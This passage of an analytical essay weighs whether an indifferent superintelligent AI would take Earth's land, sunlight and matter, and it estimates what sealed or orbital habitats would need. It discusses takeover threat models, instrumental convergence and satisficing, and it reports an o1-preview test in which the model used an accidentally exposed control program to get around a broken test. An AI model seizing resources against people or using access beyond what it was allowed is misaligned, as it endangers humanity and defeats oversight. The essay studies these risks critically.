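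An AI that wanted to exceed the limit without killing people could move them into sealed shelters, or it could block some sunlight to offset its own heat, about 12% in the example above. Crops would then grow in dimmer light, and the planet would stay warm only while the factories kept running. If they shut down and the sunshade stayed up, Earth would get 88% of its usual sunlight, too little to keep it from freezing in any of the models that Obase and colleagues ran or cited.

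## Life in sealed habitats, and the totals for billions and millions

A sealed habitat could keep people alive on an overheated or frozen planet for as long as its equipment kept working. Only small crews have tried living this way for months at a time, but their results give some idea of how much area and power it takes.

### The trials

Soviet scientists built BIOS-3 in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in 1972 to develop life support for the Moon and Mars. It was a 315 m³ underground box of welded steel. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes three runs with people inside. A crew of three stayed for six months in 1972–73, with some changes of personnel. Three men began a four-month run in 1976–77, and one left partway through. Two men spent five months inside in 1983–84, with 63 m² of crops, or about 31 m² each. The xenon lamps over the crops needed about 400 kilowatts,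 or 200 kilowatts per person (own calculation).

Biosphere 2, in the Arizona desert, was far larger. Eight people lived under its glass from September 1991 to September 1993, together with a small rainforest, a savanna, a desert and an ocean. According to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* (Ellery, 2021), the habitat covered 12,700 m² and used an average of 700 kilowatts in addition to sunlight. Per person, there were about 310 m² of farmland and 88 kilowatts of this additional power (own calculations).

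The longest recent trial took place in Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing. Two crews of four took turns living there for 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the longest single stay was 200 days. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* describes two plant cabins of 60 m² each, or 30 m² of cabin floor per person. The crews grew more than 35 crops, including wheat, potatoes and soybeans, and had a room for rearing insects.

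Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues write in *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics and sustainable lunar* (2025) that no official programme outside China is now pursuing a fully closed system for people in space. NASA planned its own test complex but cancelled the programme after 2004 and demolished the facility. The European Space Agency works on components and has never come close to sealing people inside a complete system. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (2026) still treats an earlier 105-day run of Lunar Palace as one of the most recent and detailed experiments. Crops on the International Space Station grow in chambers with only 0.13 and 0.2 m² of growing area, according to *Sustaining the Merry Space farmer with pick-and-eat crop production* (2025).

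### Air and water

Plants need less area to renew a person's air than to feed that person. *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* (Gitelson and Lisovsky, 2008) reports that 8 m² of brightly lit algae provided enough oxygen for one man in BIOS-1, the first of the Krasnoyarsk systems. Ellery estimates that about 10 m² of crops would do the same but supply only half of the person's food.

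A small habitat contains so little air that carbon dioxide can build up quickly. If the plants in BIOS-3 had stopped absorbing it, two men would have raised its concentration by one percentage point in two to three days (own calculation). Carbon dioxide levels also depend on who is in the crew. During the 105-day run of Lunar Palace, 69 m² of crops could not absorb all the carbon dioxide that three men breathed out, but could absorb what one man and two women did.

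A larger enclosure reacts more slowly, but it can still go wrong. In Biosphere 2, the decay of organic matter used up oxygen and released carbon dioxide. Some of that carbon dioxide reacted with the building's concrete, so the plants could not turn it back into oxygen. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the operators eventually pumped more in. The designers had included some 3,800 species of plants and animals, but this variety didn't prevent the loss of oxygen.

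Sealed habitats also leak air. BIOS-3 lost an average of 60 to 80 litres a day, or about 8% of its volume a year (own calculation), and Ellery puts Biosphere 2's leak rate at roughly 10% a year. A habitat on Earth could replace the lost air from outside if that air were still usable, but one in orbit would need deliveries.

Water is easier to recycle with machines. NASA reports that the Space Station has demonstrated 98% water recovery, up from 93–94%, after engineers added a device that extracts water from the brine left over from urine. At 98%, half the water would still be lost after 34 passes through the system. Each astronaut uses about a gallon (3.8 litres) a day, so the loss is about 28 litres per person per year. For 8.3 billion people it would be 0.23 km³ a year (own calculations), a trivial amount to replace from a river or a supply of ice.

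### Food and nutrients

None of these trials clearly showed a crew growing everything it needed to stay well fed. The Biosphere 2 crew initially lost about 10 kilograms each, even though growing food took up most of their time. In BIOS-3, each man's weight stayed within 830 grams of his starting weight, but the men also ate freeze-dried meat that came in through an airlock.

Ellery puts the share of food grown inside BIOS-3 at 50%, while Gitelson and Lisovsky put it at 93%. The gap may partly reflect differences between runs, since crops supplied only about a fifth of the crew's calories at the start of the first one. Daily records published by Salisbury and colleagues show that 208 of 924 grams of food, not counting water, came from outside, so about 77% grew inside (own calculation). Animal products made up about a quarter of the food by weight, which makes 93% hard to believe unless it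 leaves out the meat.

Individual crops could also fail badly. In the last run, wheat produced 496 grams a day, close to the 520 grams planned. Potatoes produced 22 grams instead of 250, probably because they need a daily period of darkness and the lamps were always on. A habitat that depended on a few crops would need large stores of food to survive a failure like that.

BIOS-3 also needed fertiliser from outside. The crew dried and stored their faeces and burned the straw, and they never returned the minerals in the ash to the plants. Only about 20% of the minerals and 40% of the nitrogen stayed in circulation. Recycling still cut the weight of supplies the crew needed to 4.6% of what it would otherwise have been, because water and oxygen would have made up most of the weight. The remaining few per cent matter more the longer a habitat runs. Salisbury and colleagues report that soaking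 plant waste in water recovers many of the minerals, so the problem looks solvable, although every extra recycling step needs more equipment.

### Repairs, children and old age

Gitelson and Lisovsky say that in many years of experiments, none of their systems failed for biological reasons, and technical devices caused all the damage. They explain that a tank of algae can regrow from a single surviving cell, while a broken pump cannot repair itself. A habitat can therefore last only until an essential machine breaks down, unless someone replaces that machine.

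They were describing their own project, and its biology had some problems. The bacteria and fungi never settled into a steady state. In the second run, nickel, chromium, aluminium and lead from the building materials rose to 10 to 20 times their starting levels in the plants and the water that fed them. None reached a harmful level, and better materials solved the problem in the third run. Salisbury and colleagues also mention small sealed flasks of algae and brine shrimp that have kept going for decades, so a closed ecosystem can last a long time, at least when it doesn't have to feed people.

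A small fault can stop a working system. *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* recounts that the brine device on the Space Station shut itself down in August 2023 because of a leak alarm. The crew found a corroded sensor but no leak. NASA and the manufacturer found ways to keep the sensor working and planned to launch a spare from Earth. Every trial has relied on outside factories in this way, and on outside power. BIOS-3 got its electricity from a hydroelectric plant 30 kilometres away.

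No trial has lasted a generation or included raising a child or caring for people in old age. *Effects of Long-Term Enclosed Environment on Human Health Based on the Analysis* reports that the four people in the last phase of the 370-day run were between 25 and 30 and had no history of serious or chronic illness. In Krasnoyarsk, a medical board examined the candidates, who had helped to build or run the system. The trials therefore provide useful figures for area and light, but much less evidence about whether an ordinary population could live this way for centuries.

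### Fixed and growing needs

Food, water, air and living space grow roughly in proportion to the number of people. Other needs hardly depend on it. A population that makes its own insulin needs a factory, trained staff and a supply of chemicals whether it has a thousand diabetics or a million. The same is true of lamps, pumps, airtight seals and the machines that make them. The total can be written as

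$$R = F + cN$$

where *R* is the resources needed, *F* is the fixed part, *c* is the amount each additional person needs and *N* is the number of people. Each person's share of the total is *c* + *F*/*N*, so the fixed part matters most when the population is small.

Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest industry able to keep sealed habitats in repair used 100 gigawatts. That would add a negligible 12 watts per person in a population of 8.3 billion, but 10 kilowatts per person in a population of 10 million (own calculations), which might double the power each person needed.

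Nobody knows how large the fixed part is. Countries with about 10 million people, such as Sweden and Portugal, have modern hospitals and a good deal of industry, but they import most of their computer chips and many of their medicines. Farmers living outdoors could manage without chips, as people did until the twentieth century, though many people who depend on modern medicine would die. People in a sealed habitat could not go back to simpler technology in the same way, because they would suffocate if the equipment that renews their air failed. If an AI supplied the parts from factories it already had, most of the fixed part would no longer count toward the human share.

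A lasting population probably needs far fewer people to avoid serious inbreeding than to maintain industry. Estimates of the genetic minimum range from about a hundred people, if they carefully plan who has children with whom, to around 40,000, if they choose partners freely and the population has to survive occasional disasters. Ten million is 250 times the highest estimate.

### Power per person

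At BIOS-3's 200 kilowatts per person, 8.3 billion people would use about 1,700 terawatts. That is 1% of the sunlight Earth intercepts, and if it came from nuclear power, it would exceed the 1,300 terawatts of new heat that would warm the planet by 2 °C (own calculations). The lamps wasted most of this power, so the figure is a poor guide to what a modern habitat would need.

The light that the crops need is a better starting point. Salisbury and colleagues estimate that growing a complete diet, including meat, would take 56 m² and 8.5 kilowatts of usable light per person, or about 150 watts per square metre. At that rate, the 63 m² of crops in BIOS-3 would have needed about 10 kilowatts of light, 2% to 3% of the electricity the lamps used.

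A diet without meat needs less. If 31 m² provided 77% of a man's food, about 41 m² would provide all of it, with 6.2 kilowatts of light. LEDs that turn 60% of their electricity into light would use about 10 kilowatts of electricity to produce that light (own calculations). Ellery's figures, 20 to 40 m² lit at 250 to 300 watts per square metre, imply 8 to 20 kilowatts of electricity with the same LEDs. Growing the best indoor wheat harvest described earlier would take 6.9 kilowatts for lamps, leaving about 3 kilowatts out of 10 for pumps, cooling, air cleaning and household use.

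Ten kilowatts per person is therefore a reasonable round figure for all needs, if the crops do well. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to 83 terawatts, which is about 0.05% of the sunlight Earth intercepts and four times the world's present energy use. For 10 million people, it is 100 gigawatts, or 0.00006% of that sunlight (own calculations).

A habitat that used this much power would rarely need heating, since almost all the electricity turns into heat indoors. Removing that heat is harder. BIOS-3 used water from the Yenisei river to cool its lamps and other equipment. In orbit, a habitat could lose heat only by radiating it, which would take roughly 22 m² of radiator per person at a radiator temperature of about 27 °C (own calculation).

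Microbial food would cut the power needed to about a sixth. Making the food takes about 1.3 kilowatts per person, and the bare household needs calculated earlier add about 0.3. At 1.6 kilowatts each, 8.3 billion people would use 13 terawatts, less than the world uses now (own calculations). They would need fats, vitamins and minerals from elsewhere, and no sealed crew has lived mainly on this kind of food.

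### The totals

The table compares three ways of keeping people alive, with separate rows for sealed habitats on the ground and in orbit. Land is a share of Earth's land, sunlight is a share of what Earth intercepts, and mass is a share of Earth's mass (own calculations).

| Arrangement | Land, 8.3 billion | Land, 10 million | Sunlight, 8.3 billion | Sunlight, 10 million | Mass, 8.3 billion | Mass, 10 million |
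|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth left as it is | All | All | All | All | All | All |
| Part of the surface farmed, present climate | 4% | 0.005% | All | All | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Sealed habitats on the ground | 6% | 0.007% | 1.7% | 0.002% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Sealed habitats in orbit | None | None | 0.24% | 0.0003% | 1.4×10⁻⁹ | 1.7×10⁻¹² |

The farming row combines 700 m² of cropland per person with 27 m² of solar farm for household energy. It includes all of Earth's sunlight because people outdoors need the whole planet to be warm, and nearly all of Earth's mass because the planet must stay intact to hold its air and oceans.

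Habitats on the ground use slightly more land than farms do. Each person needs about 60 m² for crops and living space, plus 1,000 m² of solar farm to supply 10 kilowatts. But the land can be desert, and the climate no longer matters as long as enough light reaches the panels. The entry in the mass column is still "nearly all" because an AI could not take Earth apart while people were living on it.

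Only habitats in orbit would leave the planet's matter free for other uses. The sunlight figure assumes solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity, so it is five times the 0.05% calculated above. The mass figure assumes 1,000 tonnes per person, which is a guess. Most of that mass would be shielding against radiation. On Earth the atmosphere provides most of this shielding, with about 10 tonnes of air above every square metre. Housing everyone in orbit would take more than seven times the mass of everything people have built so far, but only about a billionth of Earth's mass. The habitats would use about 1×10⁻¹² of the Sun's output, compared with 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ for leaving Earth in full sunlight.

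The sunlight figures depend most on whether people rely on the natural climate. For 10 million people, moving indoors reduces the share from all of Earth's sunlight to about a fifty-thousandth of it. The mass figures depend most on whether Earth stays in one piece, which changes the figure for 8.3 billion people by a factor of about 700 million. Supporting 8.3 billion people instead of 10 million takes 830 times as much land for farms or habitats, but the sunlight and mass required to leave Earth as it is are the same for both populations.

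Food technology matters less, but it still has a large effect on land use. With microbial food, ground habitats for everyone would need about 1% of Earth's land instead of 6%. Habitats in orbit could use mirrors to shine sunlight directly on their crops, avoiding the losses in panels and lamps and bringing the 0.24% below 0.1% (own calculations).

The figures for 10 million people in sealed habitats are the least certain, because the table leaves out the fixed needs of industry and repair. Including the illustrative 100 gigawatts would double their sunlight figures. Building a complete spare habitat for every person would roughly double the land and mass that the habitats themselves take up. Either change would be small compared with the difference between keeping people in habitats and keeping the whole planet habitable.

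## Why an indifferent AI would still take the small share

An AI that cared at all about people might think a sunlit Earth, or a set of orbital habitats, well worth the small share of resources it would need. An indifferent AI would gain nothing by leaving people that share, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would take the share for its own use, however small.

### The argument in symbols

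Suppose an AI could control resources *R*, such as the whole of the Sun's output, and leaves people a share *s* of them. *V*(*R*) is the value it gets from using resources *R* for its own goals, and *w* is the weight it gives to human survival. Its total value is then

$$U(s) = V\big((1-s)R\big) + w\,H(s)$$

*H*(*s*) is 1 if the share is large enough to keep people alive and 0 if it isn't. For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero, so the second term disappears. If *V* keeps rising with more resources, any increase in *s* lowers the total, and the best *s* is zero. Leaving people a smaller share reduces the AI's loss but doesn't eliminate it.

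Taking the share uses up some resources, *k*. The AI compares *V*(*R* − *k*), the value of taking everything, with *V*((1 − *s*)*R*), the value of leaving the share alone. Because *V* increases with resources, an indifferent AI takes the share whenever *k* is less than *sR*, that is, whenever the share contains more resources than taking it uses up.

Diminishing returns don't change this. A billionaire gains little from another thousand dollars, and an AI with nearly all the Sun's light might gain little from Earth's portion. Economists often describe such a pattern with a logarithm, *V*(*R*) = ln *R*, where every doubling of resources adds the same value. The loss from leaving people a share is then

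$$\ln R - \ln\big((1-s)R\big) = -\ln(1-s) \approx s$$

For Earth's sunlight this is 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, while a doubling of resources is worth 0.69. The AI would value Earth's light at about one part in 1.5 billion of a doubling, which is tiny but more than zero. The table compares this with other forms that *V* could take (own calculations):

| How value depends on resources | Loss from leaving Earth its sunlight | Loss from leaving orbital habitats for everyone |
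|---|---|---|
| In proportion, *V* = *R* | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the total value | 1×10⁻¹² of the total value |
| Logarithmic, *V* = ln *R* | 6.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the value of a doubling | 1.4×10⁻¹² of the value of a doubling |
| Approaching a maximum, *V* = 1 − e^(−*R*/*R*₀), with *R* = 100*R*₀ | 1.7×10⁻⁵¹ of the maximum | 4×10⁻⁵⁴ of the maximum |
| Completely flat above some amount that the AI already has | None | None |

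The losses in the third row are tiny, but the resources an AI would save by leaving Earth alone would be worth equally little to it, so the comparison between *k* and *sR* doesn't change. Diminishing returns would matter much more to an AI with even a small positive *w*, because that weight could easily exceed such a loss.

### The billionaire's $77

In the 2024 essay that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 that a billionaire keeps for himself. He multiplied Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he took to be $170 billion, by the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and got $77.18.

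Yudkowsky later added that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because a man who gave away $77 at a time would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts (own calculation), and there are far more possible gifts than that.

Rich people do give money away, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault has done good. He argues that people spend money on goals they already have. A better objection is that humanity would be asking to keep its sunlight, whereas the stranger is asking for a gift. Many billionaires who bought a company would let a former owner keep a pension of $77 a year, perhaps out of sympathy or to avoid a lawsuit or a bad reputation. In the formula, sympathy is a positive *w*, and lawsuits are part of *k*. An AI with neither reason would treat giving something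 and not taking it as the same. The analogy therefore explains why wealth alone doesn't protect people, but it provides no evidence that an AI's *w* would be zero.

### Harvesting both the Sun and the biosphere

People who expect AIs to leave for space usually compare the energy available on Earth with the energy available elsewhere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares replies that an AI can harvest both. His argument depends instead on comparing the energy in the biosphere with the energy needed to harvest it.

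Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People have plenty of land outside the forests where chimpanzees live, and many want to protect the animals. Both chimpanzee species are still endangered, because people can use the forests as well as the land they already have.

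An AI with too few machines to do everything at once would still have to choose where to send them first. If a collector yielded more energy near Mercury than on Earth, the AI would build near Mercury and leave Earth for later, but the delay might be short. If its collectors started out catching as much light as Earth does and doubled in number every year, they could capture all of the Sun's light in 31 years (own calculation). Other stars would take years to reach, while Earth's light would still be nearby.

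### How much energy is in living matter

Soares also said that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day, though he warned that he was quoting from memory. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives figures in the same ratio, with about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in the living matter on an average square metre of land and about 10⁷ joules of sunlight reaching it each day.

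A separate calculation gives nearly the same result. Living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. Most of it is plant matter, which holds about 18 megajoules per kilogram, so its total energy content is about 2×10²² joules. Spread over all land, this is 1.3×10⁸ joules per square metre, or nine days of average sunlight at the surface (own calculations).

All the sunlight reaching Earth delivers that much energy in about 32 hours. Land covers only 29% of the planet and only about half the light gets down to the surface, which is why nine days shrink to 32 hours. The table shows how long the energy in living matter would last an AI at different stages of its growth (own calculations):

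| Power the AI uses | How long living matter would supply it |
|---|---|
| As much as the world uses now (20 terawatts) | 32 years |
| 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 4 months |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 32 hours |
| The Sun's whole output | 50 microseconds |

Soares's figure is therefore about right, but burning the biosphere would help an AI only in the early stages of its growth. Christiano called the benefit a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth habitable. Soares thinks even a slight speed-up could matter to an AI that wants to settle the universe. Distant galaxies are moving away and eventually become impossible to reach, so an AI that sets out earlier can reach more of them.

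All 8.3 billion human bodies together contain roughly 4×10¹⁸ joules of chemical energy, which sunlight delivers to Earth in about 25 seconds (own rough calculation). An AI would gain much more from the land and sunlight people depend on than from their bodies, though Yudkowsky is right that people are made of useful atoms. Burning all living matter would also release its energy only once, and sunlight delivers about 27,000 times that amount to Earth over a century (own calculation).

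### Why Earth might be used first

An AI's first mines, power stations and chip factories would be on Earth. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people could die even if the AI mainly wanted other solar systems, because the most straightforward way to reach them is to use Earth's resources first.

Speed is another reason to start with what is nearby. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, also part of the supplement, that an AI would prefer fast plans because a slow plan leaves more time for something to go wrong. They imagine factories that copy themselves across the floor of shallow seas, powered by geothermal energy or by fusion using hydrogen from seawater. Both energy sources would add heat to the planet.

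Starting from the world's present energy use, the AI's industry would need about 44 doublings to match the Sun's output, but only six to warm Earth by about 2 °C. It would then be using about 3×10⁻¹² of the Sun's output (own calculations). The AI could therefore make Earth unlivable long before it had used much of the resources in space.

The AI could move its growth into space before then. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules. A square metre of solar panel that weighs a kilogram and converts a fifth of the light would collect that much energy in under three days near Earth's orbit (own calculation). Rockets waste most of their energy, so a real launch would take more, but the energy needed to leave would not keep the AI on Earth for long. It would also need factories in space that could make more factories, and until those worked, every new machine would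 have to come from Earth.

### Where the premise about resources comes from

The argument assumes that more resources would help an AI achieve most goals it might have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that highly capable AIs of almost any design would try to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Even a purely mathematical goal could give an AI a use for matter. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had earlier imagined an AI that consumes Earth to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

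Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's total value is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state. An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally. It can still use resources from that region to improve others.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and at some point produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. They prove that if a cheap lunch supplies resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long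 as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region.

A single solar panel in an empty desert would count as taking resources, so the theorem doesn't prove that the agent takes everything or that the people in the region die. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get closer to that conclusion with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it cares about. Destroying a bit releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit.

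Suppose people's region has 10 bits and the rest of the universe has 100, of which 60 are already 1. Without touching people's region, the agent can destroy 20 of the 40 zeros and use the energy to flip the other 20, ending with 80 ones. If it also destroys people's 10 bits, it can end with 85 (own example). As long as enough zeros remain elsewhere, an indifferent agent destroys all of people's bits, or all but one. If every bit elsewhere were already 1, it would gain nothing by touching people's bits.

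Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result to answer Frank Tipler, who claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that abundance elsewhere isn't enough, and that he would have to show that an agent would lose more by taking Earth's resources than it would gain. They acknowledge that their model is simple. It assumes an agent that can find the best possible plan and treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

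Yudkowsky and Soares put the premise more simply in the supplement, writing that "most goals can be better-achieved with more resources". The book itself makes the much stronger claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book also answers why an AI in such a big universe wouldn't just leave people alone.

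Some philosophers doubt that the premise supports so much. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve many goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue them. Money would help most people get what they want, yet many don't devote their lives to earning it. The formula with *V*(*R*) gets from the first claim to the second by assuming that the AI always chooses whatever it values most.

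In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices agents would tend to make if their desires were chosen at random. He finds that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. This finding is much weaker than the claim that nearly every AI would take all the resources it could reach.

### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI might have goals that it can fully achieve with limited resources. *V* would then become completely flat at some point, as in the last row of the first table, and the AI would gain nothing more from Earth's sunlight.

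Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that one unlimited goal is enough to remove this protection. Someone can have all the oxygen they need and still want to keep improving the world. If an AI's value is the sum of many parts, *V* = *V*₁ + *V*₂ + …, then *V* keeps rising as long as one part does, even if the others have levelled off.

They add that an AI with an achievable goal might never be sure it had achieved it. Their example is an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. It could use more resources to check the colour again, and then to build defences so that nobody could paint the car blue. Each extra step might raise the chance of success only slightly, but an AI that gave any weight to that increase would keep going.

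It is less certain that a real AI would act on such tiny gains. A system that ignored any improvement below one part in a million would stop checking the car fairly soon. Designers could try to build in such a threshold, an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to the economist Herbert Simon. In 1956 he proposed agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough.

Such restraint might not last. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a lazy person who finds an easy way to create a hard-working servant. A satisficing AI could likewise build a second AI that tries as hard as possible, because that would also be good enough. This shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid dangerous plans, but not that it would choose one. If a modest plan and a plan to build a tireless successor are both acceptable, its choice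 must depend on something else. An AI that took the first acceptable plan it found might well start with the modest one.

Developers could also train an AI not to try too hard. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce only a "surface patch", which would fail once the AI became much more capable or changed itself. They think a plan to push the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than a plan to push it a little and then stop. They say research so far shows this, but they have no experiment with a superintelligence.

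Yudkowsky cited a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview as evidence from an actual system. The model had to break into software and find a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control program that the testers had accidentally left open, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the string. He argued that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains this kind of persistence. The example shows how hard a model may work towards a goal, but the goal had an end point, so it doesn't show that the model would seek more after reaching it.

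Even if one AI could be satisfied, the next might not be. Yudkowsky writes that if an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If each new superintelligence had a 90% chance of being easily satisfied, the first 50 would all be easily satisfied with a probability of about 0.5% (own illustration). This assumes that the chances are independent and that the satisfied AIs would let the others be built. An AI that wanted to be left in peace might stop rivals from being built, but it could also see people as a threat, since they might build one.

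Competition could also lead an AI with modest goals to take Earth's resources, to avoid losing a conflict with other AIs. In his reply to Soares, Christiano gave conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because an AI that grew a few days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything.

The amount that satisfies an AI matters too. An AI that needed a single power station could live beside people, but one that needed the Sun's entire output could not leave Earth its light. If *V* is flat and *w* is zero, the AI gets the same value whether it takes the share or leaves it, so it has no reason to take it but also no reason to protect people. If the easiest way to build its power station poisoned a city's water, it would have no reason to choose another way.

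Satisfying an AI's goals might help more while AIs are still weak. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research compares easily satisfied preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, though almost anyone might steal if they had no other way to eat. Developers could remove this temptation by giving an AI the things it wants that take few resources to provide, so that it doesn't have to work around their controls to get them. Redwood Research warns that this would not be enough once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity, because there would still be a high risk of them taking control.

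### When taking the share would not pay

An indifferent AI would leave people alone if taking their share used more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely, because even people get a surplus of energy from the biosphere.

Earth receives so much sunlight that the one-off effort of taking it is unlikely to deter an indifferent AI. Suppose that removing people and covering the planet took as much energy as the world would use in a century at its present rate. All the sunlight reaching Earth would supply that much energy in about four days. The 7,000 km² of farmland that could feed 10 million people receives about 1.2 terawatts of sunlight, which would take about 1,600 years to supply the same amount (own calculations). People who occupied little land and could defend it well might therefore be safe from an AI with a short planning horizon, though clearing so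 small an area would probably take much less energy.

### Goals that do not concern matter

Some goals give an AI little or no use for extra resources. It might want only to honestly answer the question in front of it, or it might not care about anything that happens after the next hour. It could also have rules about its own conduct, such as never taking what belongs to someone else. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares doesn't cover such rules, because the agent's utility in it depends only on the final state of the universe, not on how the agent got there.

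Minsky's example shows that an AI can need matter for a goal that isn't about matter, since calculations need computers. But this depends on the goal being open-ended. An AI that wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might use all of Earth to find one. If it only wanted to spend an hour looking for a proof, it would have little time to build anything.

Yudkowsky expects at least one of an AI's goals to be open-ended. He argues that goals covering the whole world are simpler than goals with added limits on space, time and effort. If training accidentally gives an AI a hundred goals, one of them will probably reward every extra bit of energy. This argument is plausible if developers have little control over which goals an AI acquires, but less convincing if training also produces strong rules of conduct. A rule against taking people's land, for example, could stop an AI from taking it to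 serve an open-ended goal. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that current methods can reliably produce such rules in a superintelligence.

### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test whether current AIs stop when they have enough. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta based the tests in *BioBlue* (2025) on situations from biology and economics. In some, a language model has to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, and too much is as bad as too little. In others, it has to use a resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals with diminishing returns.

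In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas and colleagues wanted to know whether the old worry about a paperclip maximiser still applied to language models. The models at first seemed able to balance several goals and accept limits. Over longer interactions, especially with more than one goal, their behaviour drifted towards increasing a single quantity without limit. The results suggest that a model that can describe a sensible balance may still fail to keep to it.

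*SimulCost* (2026) found a related problem in a more practical setting. The test asks language models to choose settings for physics simulations, where greater precision takes more computing time. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some models reached a good enough result early but kept looking for the best one, despite instructions that every attempt added to the total computing time. Others chose far more precision than the task needed. Some models stopped too early, so the failures may reflect poor judgement about how much computing to use more than a general tendency to seek more.

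An earlier test, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), had groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. None of the models preserved the resource in every run of all three scenarios, though larger ones such as GPT-4o did better than small ones. The fishery was easier than the other two, perhaps because the models had only one thing to track. These results suggest that weak reasoning caused at least some of the overuse, and much stronger models have appeared since.

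These tests suggest that training a language model doesn't automatically give it a reliable sense of when to stop. They are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. A weak model may overshoot a target because it loses track of its instructions, and a stronger one might stop making that mistake. Passing such tests wouldn't establish what a superintelligence would want either, because a language model that stops at the right number of fish has never had the chance to rule the universe. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about a friend who shows no interest in ruling it.

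## What leaving people their share would cost an AI

An AI that left people their share would give up some land and sunlight, but it might lose more through delay. Factories that had to supply people and keep the planet habitable would grow more slowly at first, which would delay everything the AI did afterwards.

In his 2023 reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. For comparison, he estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thought that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. The delay would be hours or days on the views he associates with MIRI and finds implausible.

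Greenblatt gave similar estimates in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth.

Neither of them shows how he got from a delay to a share of resources, but astronomy provides a way to check.

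### How delay becomes a share

Because space is expanding ever faster, some galaxies that a spacecraft or a light signal could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, measured by where they are today. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius *R* shrinks by about one light-year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is about three times the fraction by which the radius shrinks:

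$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta R}{R} = \frac{3}{16.5\times10^{9}} \approx 1.8\times10^{-10}$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The table applies his figures to other delays (own calculations, except for one year and the share for a million years):

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2×10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0003 |
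| 1 day | 5×10⁻¹³ | 0.008 |
| 1 month | 1.7×10⁻¹¹ (one part in 60 billion) | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 2×10⁻¹⁰ (one part in 5 billion) | 3 |
| 5 years | 1×10⁻⁹ (one part in a billion) | 15 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million |

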